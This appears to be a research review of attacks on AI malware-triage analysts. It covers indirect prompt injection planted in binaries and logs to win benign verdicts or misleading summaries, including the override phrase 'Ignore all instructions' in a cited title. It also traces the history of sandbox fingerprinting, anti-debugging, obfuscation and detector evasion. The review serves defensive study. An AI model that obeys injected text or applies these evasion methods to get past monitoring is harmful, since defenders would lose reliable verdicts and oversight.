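# Attacks on the judgment of AI security analysts, and what the history of sandbox evasion and anti-reversing predicts

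## What an AI security analyst reads and how its judgment can fail

An AI security analyst is a language model, working alone or with software tools, that reads evidence about a possible attack and reports what the evidence shows. The evidence may be a program file, source code, an email, or server traffic logs. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions, use these analysts largely for triage, the first sorting of files and alerts into those to dismiss and those to examine further. An analysis usually ends in a verdict such as benign, suspicious or malicious.

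AI analysts are attractive because they can at least briefly examine the many files that human experts never get to. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans suspicious files for anyone who uploads them, receives more than two million files a day. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) puts the share of new files that human experts used to take apart at under 1%, even in large operations.

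For decades, attackers have written malware that detects when it is running on an analyst's machine, or whose code is exhausting for people to read. Some now also include text meant for an AI reader. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) counted 84 malware samples with such text, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. What the text can achieve depends on how much of it reaches the model and what happens to the model's answer.

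### One file, from upload to verdict

On 18 October 2025 VirusTotal received a macOS program that none of its more than 70 antivirus engines recognised as malicious. It was one of 9,981 Apple programs new to the service that day, and VirusTotal ran all of them through Code Insight, its AI analyst.

The program arrived as a binary, which is compiled machine instructions rather than readable source code. Software called a decompiler can turn a binary back into something like source code, but the result is often too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Google's Gemini, the model behind Code Insight, has a window of a million tokens (word fragments), and Quintero and colleagues still found full decompilation too long, too slow and too expensive. Their software instead sends Gemini a shorter digest in a single call. The digest contains the points where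 execution begins, the functions that the program uses from the operating system or provides to other programs, the readable text inside the file (its "strings"), and summaries of selected functions.

According to Gemini's analysis, the program fetched a second script from a remote server, ran it, and sent out data from the victim's machine. A human reverse engineer later confirmed every detail. Three antivirus engines flagged the file nine days after it arrived, and eleven did by 28 October.

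Here Code Insight used only static analysis, which examines a program without running it. In dynamic analysis, the defender runs the program and watches what it does, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated and monitored machine. Static analysis can miss anything the program downloads later, while dynamic analysis shows only what the program did during that session. A language model can work from either, since a sandbox's record of behaviour is also text.

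*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study of attacks on AI triage, describes the general form of the static pipeline. An "evidence builder" parses the file into a structured record. The model reads the record and returns a verdict, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a written explanation. Because the record contains only what the evidence builder selects, the model cannot weigh anything left out, and a few prominent strings can count for far more than their share of the original file would suggest.

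The next part is the harness, the software around the model that feeds it evidence, gives it any tools it has, and acts on its answer. VirusTotal's own harness only displays the model's opinion for a person to read. For extensions to one popular code editor, the site now also displays an outside company's AI verdict, as *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced. Other harnesses give the same opinion much more power. Since February 2026, OpenClaw, a project whose AI agent runs on the user's own computer, has sent every add-on in its public marketplace to Code Insight. A benign verdict approves the add-on for publication without human review, a suspicious one attaches a warning, and a malicious one blocks the download. OpenClaw repeats the scans daily and tells users that a clean result does not make an add-on safe.

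### The attacker's share of the prompt

A model's prompt is all the text it receives for a task. In triage, that means the developer's instructions, perhaps a question from a human analyst, and the evidence. The evidence comes from the malware's author, who chose the file's strings, the names of its parts, the product details in its header and, if it is a script, the comments.

Network logs have the same property, though it is less obvious. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that servers routinely record the web address visitors request, the browser they claim to use, and the username they try at the login page. An outsider chooses all of these. The attacker needs no access to the defender's systems and no trick to deliver the text, because the server logs it from the same request that carries the intrusion.

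Injected text is text that an attacker places in a file, log or message to influence a model that reads it. Researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection because the attacker relies on the defender to pass the text to the model. It can work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as one sequence of tokens. Conventional software can enforce a boundary between the two. For example, a properly written database query treats a username as data, whatever characters it contains. A language model has only a trained tendency to follow the developer's instructions over instructions it finds in a document.

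Developers can strengthen the tendency. Pandey and Bhujang put each log field inside labelled tags and told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that the contents were untrusted data. The success rate of injected text, averaged over all their attacks and tasks, fell from 26.6% to 17.3%. These exact figures come from one fairly old model and should not be applied to the strongest systems of late 2026. The rate did not drop to zero because the tags and the warning are themselves just more text in the prompt, which is also true for newer systems.

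Fetterman's design rule is that a pipeline should treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as instruction. The rule is good but covers only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues tested injected text that gives no orders and falsely describes the program as harmless. A model could ignore every command in the file and still be misled by the description. Strings in a binary are claims by its author, and the pipelines that Choi and colleagues criticise pass them on as if they were facts about the program. A pipeline can check some claims outside the model. For instance, if a string names a vendor, which proves nothing by itself, the pipeline can look for a valid cryptographic signature from that vendor, which is strong evidence.

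### Four ways for the judgment to fail

The simplest failure is a wrong verdict, which can happen without an attacker. Code Insight described the behaviour of a component of Hopper, a legitimate decompiler, quite accurately but called it malicious because it lacked the context that such behaviour is normal for that product. Choi and colleagues found the opposite error when they gave 50 unmanipulated malicious Windows programs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which labelled only 35 of them malicious. An experiment on injected text therefore has to measure the change from such a baseline, since the raw error rate also includes the model's ordinary mistakes.

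Wrong verdicts are also hard to notice. Microsoft (2025) observes in *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* that malware classification has no "computable validator", meaning that no program can confirm a verdict the way a test suite can check code. Confirmation requires expert review, which is scarce and which triage is meant to save. Errors also don't always appear as wrong labels. When Pandey and Bhujang asked an undefended model to summarize malicious log entries, one type of injected text succeeded 96% of the time. The summaries left out the attack, played it down, or concluded that no action was needed, but none explicitly said "benign", so a monitor looking for that label would have missed them all.

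Sometimes there is no verdict. The model may refuse to answer, or a guardrail, a safety layer that blocks input or output resembling forbidden content, may intervene. Malware is full of such content, and attackers have tried to exploit this. The model may also answer "unknown", which Choi and colleagues rank between benign and suspicious on their scale because an abstention prompts no immediate action from an analyst. The effect of a missing verdict depends on the harness. If the harness sends unanswered cases to a person, the attacker gains a delay but may draw attention to the file. If it lets them through, a missing verdict helps the attacker as much as "benign" would. An experimental plugin that supplies VirusTotal verdicts to an AI agent lets the agent carry on by default whenever VirusTotal is unreachable.

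An attack can lower a model's confidence without changing its verdict. In the ALIBI experiments, GPT-5.5 Pro's stated confidence fell by 0.074 on average for the manipulated files that it still called malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 0.019. These shifts are small and were measured on ten and twenty files. They matter when a later step uses the confidence score, such as a threshold for automatic blocking or a queue sorted by certainty, but may otherwise matter very little. The same is true of a downgrade from malicious to suspicious, which can move a file down the queue without clearing it.

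The last failure is wasted effort, which may occur even when the verdict is correct. A decoy, meaning content with no function in the attack that is there to mislead or occupy the analyst, can use up model calls, fill the context window, or send a human after a false lead. Quintero and colleagues estimate that one false alert can take up hours of an analyst's time. Ordinary errors already waste a lot of effort this way. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a survey of practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The survey did not ask whether anyone had caused those errors on purpose. Many teams would struggle to tell, since only 25% track the share of real threats their AI catches.

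### Analysts that read and analysts that act

The model in Pandey and Bhujang's study cannot take actions such as querying a database or closing an alert, so injected text can at worst produce a misleading report, which a person may or may not believe.

Project Ire, a prototype that Microsoft presented in August 2025, identifies a file's type and structure, reconstructs the paths that execution can take through the program, and then calls decompilers and other tools on one function after another. It records each result in an auditable "chain of evidence". A separate validator checks the claims in the draft report against that chain and against statements from human experts. In one published case, the validator found that the system had described a function as an anti-debugging measure without adequate support.

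On a public set of Windows drivers, 98% of the files that Project Ire flagged were malicious (its precision), and it found 83% of the malicious ones (its recall). The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify. Precision there was 89%, but recall was 26%, so it missed about three-quarters of the malware. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the result is a reason to be cautious about a "benign" verdict, even from a careful analyst that uses tools.

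An analyst that can use tools to inspect the code has some means of testing a claim it finds in a string. But every tool call also brings back more text from the attacker's file, and a model that can issue commands can be steered into issuing harmful ones. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes set-ups in which general-purpose models operate reverse-engineering software directly, sometimes with authority to run shell commands, which can do nearly anything the machine's user can do. Check Point's researchers asked how far anyone should trust a model that processes hostile input, decides the verdict and may also have broad control of the computer. Pandey and Bhujang expect tool-using analysts to offer attackers a larger target, though they did not test any.

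### How much the analysts decide alone

Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent in its Defender security suite that falls between an AI analyst that only reads and one with a command line. The agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it marks the alert as false and resolves it. If it judges the threat real, it leaves the incident open for a human analyst.

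This is a sensible way to save labour, but people review only what the agent considers dangerous. Whatever it considers harmless is closed without human review, unless somebody later reads the explanation that the agent files with each decision. An attacker wants the agent to judge a threat harmless, and that mistake gets less scrutiny. As of May 2026, the agent was generally available for emails that users report as phishing or malware, while its handling of cloud and identity alerts was still in preview.

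Microsoft has been more cautious about letting AI carry out repairs. Its Project Perception, launched in July 2026, aims to find, triage and fix security problems in a single cycle, but for now the company keeps a human in the loop for autonomous action, according to *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026). By November, Microsoft was presenting Perception as the basis of its security products, as the title of *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception* (Holeček, 2026) indicates.

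Surveys suggest that AI use is now normal and full autonomy rare. Bromiley reports that the share of practitioners whose organisations actively use AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Among those users, 27% called their deployment mature, and 7% called it fully autonomous, with very little oversight. The most common task for generative AI was reading logs, at 56%. For decisions without human interaction, 37% would trust AI to triage alerts and 30% to confirm a real threat. The SANS Institute polled 536 practitioners for this survey, which Microsoft and Google helped sponsor, so the percentages are only a rough guide to practice.

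A separate SANS survey of 444 people who work in security operations had similar results, though its category of "AI or ML tools" includes older machine learning as well as language models. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents use such tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use them informally. For example, an analyst may paste evidence into a chat window with no agreed rule for what to do when the answer is wrong or missing. In this group, Crowley worries about "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

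## The historical record of malware that detects sandboxes and debuggers

Before language models, security analysts used other automated tools, including sandboxes, to judge whether a file was dangerous. Malware authors have worked to defeat sandboxes for about two decades. Their main method is environment fingerprinting, in which the malware looks for signs that it is running on an analysis system rather than a victim's machine. If it finds them, it can quit or do something harmless, so that the sandbox records nothing malicious. Malware authors use the same method against debuggers, which human analysts use to pause a running program and step through it one instruction at a time.

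### Cheap analysis on virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one. Its operator can infect it, record what happens, discard it and start again from a clean copy. *BareBox* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2011) says that analysts used virtual machines and emulators (which imitate a processor in software) because they were isolated and easy to restore. By 2007, security companies typically examined unknown files on such simulated systems, according to *Detecting System Emulators* (Raffetseder, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007).

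The earliest class of fingerprinting exploits traces that virtual machines and debuggers leave on a system. The makers of virtual machines wanted them to run ordinary software and had little reason to disguise them, so the product's name appeared in places such as devices, drivers and support programs. Debuggers weren't disguised either, because their makers designed them for programmers fixing their own software.

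In *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware*, Chen, Andersen and colleagues (2008) tested 6,900 malware samples collected between September 2006 and September 2007. They ran each sample for about two minutes in each of three environments, an ordinary Windows machine, a virtual machine, and an ordinary machine with a debugger attached, and compared the lasting changes it made, such as new files and altered settings. Of the 6,222 samples with usable results, at least 4% did less in the virtual machine, and about 40% did less under the debugger. One variant of the Storm Worm, a notorious program of the time, installed two files and disabled the Windows firewall on the ordinary machine. In the virtual machine it only disabled the firewall, and under the debugger it quit without changing anything.

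The 40% figure probably somewhat overstates deliberate evasion, because a debugger can disturb a program in ways its author never planned for. The gap between the two figures is still large, so malware authors in 2007 seem to have worried more about human experts with debuggers than about automated sandboxes.

### Why a perfect disguise is out of reach

Defenders responded by hiding these traces. They renamed the telltale files and drivers, and intercepted malware's queries to the operating system so that the results matched those of an ordinary computer. Some hoped to build a virtual machine that no program could distinguish from real hardware.

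Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007) that it was infeasible to make a virtual machine indistinguishable from real hardware. Two of the four worked at VMware and XenSource, which made virtual machine software. The group sorted the differences between virtual and real hardware into three kinds. Logical differences are things a real computer would not contain. VMware's product always simulated the same old Intel chipset, so a program could find two modern AMD processors on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. Resource differences arise because the software that runs the virtual machine uses some of the same memory and processor cache as the program inside it. Timing differences arise because some operations take longer, or vary more in length, when software simulates them.

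Timing differences are the hardest sign of a virtual machine to hide. The virtual machine can slow its internal clock to conceal the delay, but a program can still compare the speeds of two operations, one that needs simulation and one that doesn't. Getting every such comparison right requires simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle, and simulators that accurate ran about 25,000 times slower than real hardware. If defenders accepted that slowdown, attackers could skip very slow machines. The program can also check a clock elsewhere on the network, and the virtual machine's own clocks fall further behind that one as it does more work to make them agree with each other.

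Garfinkel and colleagues make a strong argument that no disguise can work on every check, including ones the defender has never seen. They deliberately left out countermeasures that answer known checks falsely, because these require knowing the check in advance. Much of the practical work since has consisted of such countermeasures, which helps explain how sandboxes stayed useful although nobody could make them undetectable.

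### Watching from outside, and on real hardware

Researchers still tried to make their analysers harder to detect. *Ether* (Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues, 2008) used new features of Intel processors designed to make virtual machines more efficient. Its analyser ran entirely outside the malware's operating system, so the malware had no monitoring program to find.

They started by defining transparency formally. Let P be a malicious program and E the environment it runs in. The trace T(P, E) is the ordered list of the program's own instructions that the processor executes there. Let A be E with an analyser added. The analyser is transparent if T(P, A) = T(P, E) for every P, meaning that no program ever takes a different path because of the analyser.

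Dinaburg and colleagues derived five requirements from this:

- The analyser must have more privilege than the malware can gain.
- Any side effect of the analyser must be one that it can intercept and conceal.
- Each basic instruction must do exactly what it would have done without the analyser.
- The analyser must handle interruptions to the program without leaving a visible change.
- Every clock must give the reading it would have given without the analyser.

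An emulator reimplements a processor in software, and no general procedure can prove that the copy matches the original for all programs. Ether avoided this problem by running the malware's instructions on the real processor.

The team tested Ether on 15 packing tools, which compress or encrypt a program's code so that it becomes readable only when the program runs. Many of these tools add checks for analysis systems. Ether recovered the hidden code in all 15 cases, compared with 12 for Renovo, which uses an emulator, and 6 for PolyUnpack, which runs inside the same operating system as the malware. But Ether's detailed mode was too slow for real-time use, and malware could still detect it using an outside clock. Ether also hid only itself. If E is itself a virtual machine, an analyser can meet the definition of perfect transparency while the virtual machine around it remains obvious.

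*Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization* (2016) describes tests of methods for recognising virtual machines that use the processor's virtualization features. The methods detected all 31 public sandboxes tested, and one also detected a commercial sandbox with features meant to prevent evasion.

A more drastic option is bare-metal analysis, which runs the malware on an ordinary physical computer instead of a virtual machine. Restoring that computer after each infection is slow, and any monitoring software installed on it gives malware something else to detect. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) addressed both problems by using networked disks that could be reset quickly and by keeping monitoring software off the machines while the malware ran. As a result, the system collected much less information. It could record network traffic and, afterwards, changes to the disk, but not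 what the program did in memory.

This was enough to compare what a sample did in different environments. BareCloud ran each sample at the same time on a physical machine, on Ether, in an emulator and in a conventional virtual machine. A sample that acted maliciously on the physical machine but not in the other environments was probably evading analysis. The advantage of this method is that the defender does not have to know which sign the malware looked for.

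Behaviour can also differ for innocent reasons, such as random file names or a remote server that answers one machine and not another. Kirat and colleagues gave the four systems the same software and the same replies to certain network requests. They also compared behaviour level by level, starting with the type of object affected (files or the network, say), then its name, then what the program did to it. With a simple count of matching items, two runs that shared dozens of file changes would look nearly identical even if only one of them contacted a server. BareCloud then combined the differences between the physical machine and the other systems into a score from 0 to 1.

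On a test set of 111 evasive and 119 non-evasive samples, BareCloud produced no false alarms at a threshold of 0.84 but caught only 40.2% of the evasive samples. At the same threshold, it flagged 5,835 of 110,005 recent samples (5.3%). This percentage isn't an estimate of how common evasion was, because the threshold misses most evasive samples and a filter had first picked out files likely to be sensitive to their environment.

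Kirat and colleagues acknowledge that comparing malware's behaviour across environments works only if the malware fails to detect at least one of them. If it detects them all, it behaves the same way in each and the comparison shows nothing suspicious.

### Delay, absent users and wear

Even a physical machine in a laboratory differs from a victim's machine. It processes one file after another on a schedule, usually with nobody at the keyboard, and is wiped between files. Several classes of evasion exploit these differences, which have nothing to do with virtualisation.

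Malware can evade a sandbox by waiting. A service with a long queue can spend only a few minutes on each file, so a program that does nothing for longer than that will seem harmless. Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues (2018) point out in *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* that such a program doesn't have to detect anything, because it waits on every machine. Hiding the sandbox better therefore doesn't help. The defender can cut the wait short and move the machine's clock forward to match, but then again faces the difficulty of keeping all the clocks consistent.

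Other malware checks for signs of a human user, such as mouse movements, clicks and pauses, which an unattended sandbox lacks unless its operators simulate them. Afianian and colleagues call this a reverse Turing test, because a program tries to determine whether it is dealing with a human. In 2018 they saw it as a growing trend, but still considered fingerprinting the main tactic.

In 2017, researchers described another class of sandbox detection, which checks for signs of ordinary use. A computer that someone has used for a year has accumulated documents, browsing history and the remains of old software. A sandbox restored to the same clean state after every file has hardly any of this, whether it is virtual or physical. BareCloud's designers had already put saved passwords, browser history and documents on their machines, mainly to draw out behaviour that an empty machine would not show.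 Planting a believable year of use is much more work than planting a few files, especially since it has to vary between machines so that it does not become a fingerprint.

All of this assumes that attackers know what sandboxes look like. Many sandboxes are open to the public and run any program they receive. Yokoyama, Ishii and colleagues (2016) warned in *SandPrint* that anyone can therefore learn a sandbox's characteristics by submitting a program. They wrote a program that measured its surroundings and sent out the measurements, submitted it to 20 malware analysis services, and collected 2,666 reports. One finding was that restoring a machine from a saved snapshot can itself reveal a sandbox.

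Keeping a sandbox private only partly solves the problem. Analysis services pass samples to one another, so a measuring program submitted to a public service may also run in a private one, as Kirat and colleagues had noted two years earlier. A defender can stop the measurements from getting out by cutting off all network access, but will then miss much of what real malware does.

### Making real machines look like sandboxes

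Analysis systems could not be made to look exactly like real machines, so some researchers made real machines look like analysis systems. Chen and colleagues put a few false signs of virtual machines and debuggers on an ordinary computer and reran their samples. Of the 2,625 samples that had done less in a real virtual machine or under a real debugger, 656 (a quarter) also showed less malicious behaviour on this computer. The researchers argue that a cautious attacker should make malware quit at the first suspicious sign, because failing to detect a real analysis system may expose it, even though quitting spares some real victims.

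Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Evasive Windows Malware*, tested the idea again on newer malware. It worked on 14 of 18 samples, failed on two and ended in a crash on another two. The 14 successes came from three groups of samples that shared much of their code, so they are closer to a handful of independent cases than to evidence of a 78% success rate. The paper proposed false signs as a way to slow the spread of an infection, not to replace detection.

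### How common the checks became

The largest measurement of these techniques covers malware from 2016 to early 2021. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) ran 183,340 Windows programs, 9,871 of them harmless, in 150 virtual machines on a single server. They looked for 53 known techniques in seven categories, including debuggers, virtual machines, timing and machine resources.

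A program that detects the sandbox may quit after its first check, and the researchers would never see the rest. Their tool, Pepper, therefore returned false results to the 17 techniques that could have exposed it or cut the analysis short. For example, it shortened long waits and adjusted the clock to match. This is the kind of active countermeasure that Garfinkel and colleagues had set aside, and it worked well on known checks. Of the 2020 samples, 40.4% used at least one technique, and almost all of those (40.3% of the samples) went on to show substantial activity.

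| Programs | Number that started | Share using at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Malware first seen in 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% |
| Malware first seen in 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% |
| Malware first seen in 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% |
| Malware first seen in 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% |
| Malware first seen in 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% |
| Up to 100 samples per malware family, December 2020 to January 2021 | 59,468 | 42.1% |
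| Malware from targeted campaigns | 3,601 | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 4,905 | 8.4% |

The rise was modest, and all of it came after 2018. More than a decade after the first checks became widely known, most malware in this collection used none of the techniques that Pepper counted. Evasive samples used a median of one. Targeted malware used these techniques no more often than ordinary malware, although one might expect its developers to be the most careful.

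Debugger checks and timing tricks also became more common, while virtual machine checks declined. The most popular virtual machine check of 2016 and 2017, which looked at the manufacturer's code in a network adapter's address, ranked eighth in 2018 and had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020. Maffia and colleagues reported virtual machine checks in about 20% of recent malware and debugger checks in about 80%. These must be shares of the evasive samples, because only about 40% of all samples used any evasion technique.

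Maffia and colleagues suggest that virtual machine checks probably declined because businesses had moved their servers onto virtual machines, so malware that refused to run there would have missed some of the most valuable victims. Garfinkel and colleagues had predicted this in 2007, and Dinaburg and colleagues repeated the prediction a year later. Maffia and colleagues did not test the explanation, for instance by checking whether malware aimed at servers dropped the checks first. I still find it persuasive because it also fits the rise in debugger checks. Few victims run a debugger, so malware that avoids debuggers loses almost no victims.

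### Checks that harmless programs share

Some supposed evasion techniques turned out to be normal programming. Maffia and colleagues took 10,000 samples that used the ten most common techniques and ran each one twice, once with the check returning a reassuring result and once with it returning a suspicious one. For four of the techniques, the samples behaved the same way both times in about 92% of cases. These four check how long the computer has been on, whether it is a virtual machine, where the mouse pointer is and how many processors are available. Harmless programs use the same information to estimate how long a task will take, open a menu beside the pointer or divide up work. Some compilers insert the query that reveals a virtual machine into every program they build. By contrast, only 4% of the samples behaved the same way when three common debugger checks returned suspicious results.

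Maffia and colleagues left the four ambiguous techniques out of all their later figures, including those in the table. This may explain why other estimates are so much higher. Grooten (2016) wrote in *Defeating sandbox evasion* that most modern malware looks for signs of a sandbox, whereas they found any of the remaining techniques in only 32% of that year's samples. But more than half of the programs in each of their collections made the virtual machine query that they excluded. Counting that query as evasion would classify most malware as evasive, along with a great deal of harmless software.

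Even after the exclusion, 8.4% of harmless programs used at least one technique, so such checks are weak evidence that a file is malicious. If a service received 1,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones, about 84 of the harmless files and 40 of the malicious ones would contain a check at the 2020 rates. About two-thirds of the files flagged for containing a check would therefore be harmless. The true rate for harmless software may be higher, because the collection contained few commercial games, which often use the same techniques to prevent piracy.

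### What the counts miss

Maffia and colleagues counted only already documented techniques. They kept a sample in the yearly collections only if at least ten antivirus engines had flagged it as malicious. That rule keeps out harmless files, but it also removes malware that evaded most engines, which is the malware of most interest. The study covered one kind of Windows program and left out several others, such as those built on Microsoft's .NET platform.

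In other respects, the figures overstate the amount of fingerprinting. The most common technique in the 2016–2020 malware erases part of a program's description of itself from memory, which makes it harder for an analyst to copy out the unpacked code. The technique doesn't detect anything. Packing tools often add such measures automatically, so the malware's author may not have chosen them.

The decline in virtual machine checks is also less certain than it looks. The query that Maffia and colleagues excluded can detect a virtual machine, and they concede that a small fraction of malware uses it for evasion. Some malware writers may have switched to it from the older checks, and part of the published decline would then reflect that switch.

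Finally, a count of distinct files doesn't measure how many attacks use them. Chen and colleagues matched their samples against a log from honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks, and found only 101 samples in both. The 69 that did less under a debugger accounted for 93.9% of the recorded sightings, and the 20 that did less in a virtual machine accounted for 17.3%. The overlap is too small to support a general estimate, but it shows that a behavior's share of files can differ greatly from its share of attacks.

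## The historical record of obfuscation, decoys and noise

Environment fingerprinting works against dynamic analysis, since malware has to be running to inspect its environment. Malware authors counter static analysis and human readers with anti-reversing, meaning any measure that makes a program hard to take apart and understand. Much of it is obfuscation, which is rewriting code to make it harder to read without changing what it does. Attackers have also fooled automated detectors, including network intrusion detectors, spam filters and antivirus products based on machine learning, by giving them misleading or excessive input. Both histories are relevant to AI analysts because they read code and also judge it.

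### Packing and misleading disassemblers

Malware authors typically pack their programs, which leaves a static analyser with only a small unpacking routine and a block of compressed or encrypted data. But the routine has to restore the code before it can run, and a defender can then copy the code out of memory, as Ether did.

After code is unpacked, a disassembler translates its bytes into readable instructions. This is difficult on Intel's x86 processors because an instruction can be one to fifteen bytes long and can start at any byte. A disassembler that starts one byte too late produces real-looking instructions that the program never runs.

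*Obfuscation of Executable Code to Improve Resistance to Static Disassembly* (Linn and Debray, 2003) describes a tool built to cause more of these errors and make them last longer. Linn and Debray wanted to protect commercial software, so the "attacker" in their paper is the reverse engineer. Their tool added junk bytes that never run and rerouted the program's jumps, which broke the assumptions disassemblers make about ordinary code.

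They measured the result with a "confusion factor", the share of real instruction addresses that the disassembler missed. Across eight benchmark programs, it averaged 39% for a simple free disassembler and 65% for IDA Pro, the leading commercial one. IDA Pro made at least one error in 85% of functions. The obfuscated programs ran 13% slower on average, though five of the eight did not slow down measurably.

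IDA Pro scored worse partly because it was more conservative. It translated only the bytes it classified as definitely code and left the rest as raw data, so many of its "errors" were gaps. These are easier for an analyst to notice than wrong instructions, which look like correct ones.

A year later, Kruegel, Robertson and colleagues (2004) responded in *Static Disassembly of Obfuscated Binaries* with a disassembler that treated every byte as the possible start of an instruction and used the program's jumps to work out which candidates fitted together. It filled the remaining gaps with the sequences most typical of ordinary programs. It correctly identified 90% of the instructions in the same eight programs, and 97% once they had tailored it to Linn and Debray's tool. It took less than half a minute per program.

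Kruegel and colleagues argue that the arms race between obfuscation and analysis usually favours the defender, who is taking the program apart. An obfuscated program has to stay reasonably small and fast, while the defender's analysis has no such limits. The defender also moves second and can study the particular obfuscation tool. Kruegel and colleagues cite a 2001 proof that no obfuscator can hide every property of every program.

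The argument is weaker for malware than for commercial software, because malware runs on somebody else's computer and its author has little reason to care if it is slow. Moving second helps only after somebody has noticed the new technique and found time to study it, and analysts rarely have that time during triage. The 90% result also rested on assumptions about what an obfuscator would do, including that both outcomes of a conditional jump are possible. Linn and Debray had already discussed breaking that assumption, although their tool did not do it.

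### The limits of static analysis

By 2007, researchers had built detectors that looked for signs of malicious behaviour, such as a program copying itself to another folder, rather than for exact instructions. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) asked how well these detectors would work against an attacker who took them into account.

Their tool hid the fixed numbers in a program, such as the addresses of its data and of the functions it calls, by replacing each one with a calculation that always gives the same result. An analyser cannot easily tell that the result is always the same without running the code. In one version, finding the exact result means solving a case of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly.

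The researchers applied the tool to three well-known worms. Four commercial virus scanners had recognised all three originals. Once the tool had altered them, two scanners missed every worm, and the other two still caught two each because their signatures matched stored data that the tool had not changed. One of the newer behaviour-based detectors went from catching all three to catching none.

That detector relied on IDA Pro for disassembly. Its rules for recognising malicious behaviour were sound, but the obfuscation made IDA Pro's output so poor that the detector could no longer find the relevant function calls. An AI analyst depends on its evidence builder in the same way, so improving the model does not help if the digest it receives is wrong.

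The mathematical result covers only the difficulty of finding every hidden number exactly, which a defender may not need to do. Moser and colleagues mentioned treating visible obfuscation as suspicious in itself, but legitimate companies also obfuscate software to protect it from copying, so this would produce false alarms. They preferred dynamic analysis, because most obfuscation stops working once the code runs. The advice was reasonable, but it pushed defenders towards sandboxes, which malware uses other techniques to evade.

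A patient analyst can still read a program protected by any of these measures, because the processor must eventually execute the real instructions. Obfuscation makes that reading take more time and money, which matters most when a defender has only seconds or cents to spend on each file.

### Intrusion detectors that misread traffic

In the 1990s, a typical network intrusion detector copied passing traffic and searched it for patterns of known attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, identified a basic weakness in this design. The effect of a packet, a small unit of network traffic, depends on how the receiving computer handles it, which the detector cannot determine with certainty.

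Computers differ in how they handle damaged, duplicated or out-of-order packets. If an intrusion detector accepts a packet that the target rejects, an attacker can add material that only the detector reads. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. They called the reverse case evasion, where the target accepts a packet that the detector rejects, so the detector misses part of what the target receives. Injected text in malware resembles insertion because it has no effect on the victim's computer and is meant only for the system that judges the file.

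Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with 27 scripted tests, all based on one known attack against web servers. Two baseline tests confirmed that each product recognised the attack in its ordinary form. A real computer received the same packets, so the researchers could compare what it reconstructed with what the detector reported.

All four products failed every fragmentation test they took. Networks routinely fragment packets, splitting them into smaller pieces, and in the simplest tests the pieces arrived complete and in order. The researchers warned against ranking the products by number of failures, because a single bug could make a product fail a whole group of tests. One of the four was also a beta version of a general monitoring system, which its makers had not designed as a finished intrusion detector.

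A bug of this kind is easy to fix, but the underlying problem is harder. The detector would need information on how every computer on the network handles unusual traffic, and even on whether a particular machine has run out of memory and is discarding packets.

### Exhaustion and floods of false alerts

An attacker can also overload the detector instead of misleading its judgment. The detector has to follow the traffic of every computer on the network, while each computer processes only its own. Ptacek and Newsham described how an attacker could use up the detector's processor time, memory, disk space or network capacity with meaningless work.

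A "fail-open" security system leaves the network reachable but unprotected when it breaks down, while a "fail-closed" one blocks access. A detector that only watches traffic is always fail-open. The plugin that lets an AI agent carry on when VirusTotal is unreachable is also fail-open, but that is a default setting that can be changed.

A flood of false alerts exhausts the people who read them. The attacker sends harmless traffic that resembles known attacks, and the alert for the real attack arrives among thousands of others. If a team can examine 50 alerts a day and chooses them at random from 5,000, each alert has a 1% chance of being examined that day. The detector may have matched every pattern correctly, so better accuracy on individual patterns would not solve the problem. The drawback for the attacker is that the defenders learn from the flood that somebody is interested in them.

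Automatic responses can make false alerts more damaging. Some detectors could block any address that seemed to be the source of an attack. An attacker can forge the source address of many kinds of traffic, so Ptacek and Newsham warned that such a detector might cut an organisation off from servers it depends on. They concluded that some types of attack may never justify an automatic response.

They based their case for these dangers on how the systems worked. None of the 27 tests involved a flood of false alerts, so the paper does not show how many it takes to overwhelm a human team.

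### Innocent words in spam

Spam filters were among the first widely used systems that learned to make judgments about text from an adversary. Many used a method called naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence. The filter computes the odds that a message is spam:

log odds = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter adds to a message's score for each word that is more common in spam, subtracts for each word that is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore get an unchanged advertisement past the filter by adding enough words that are common in legitimate mail.

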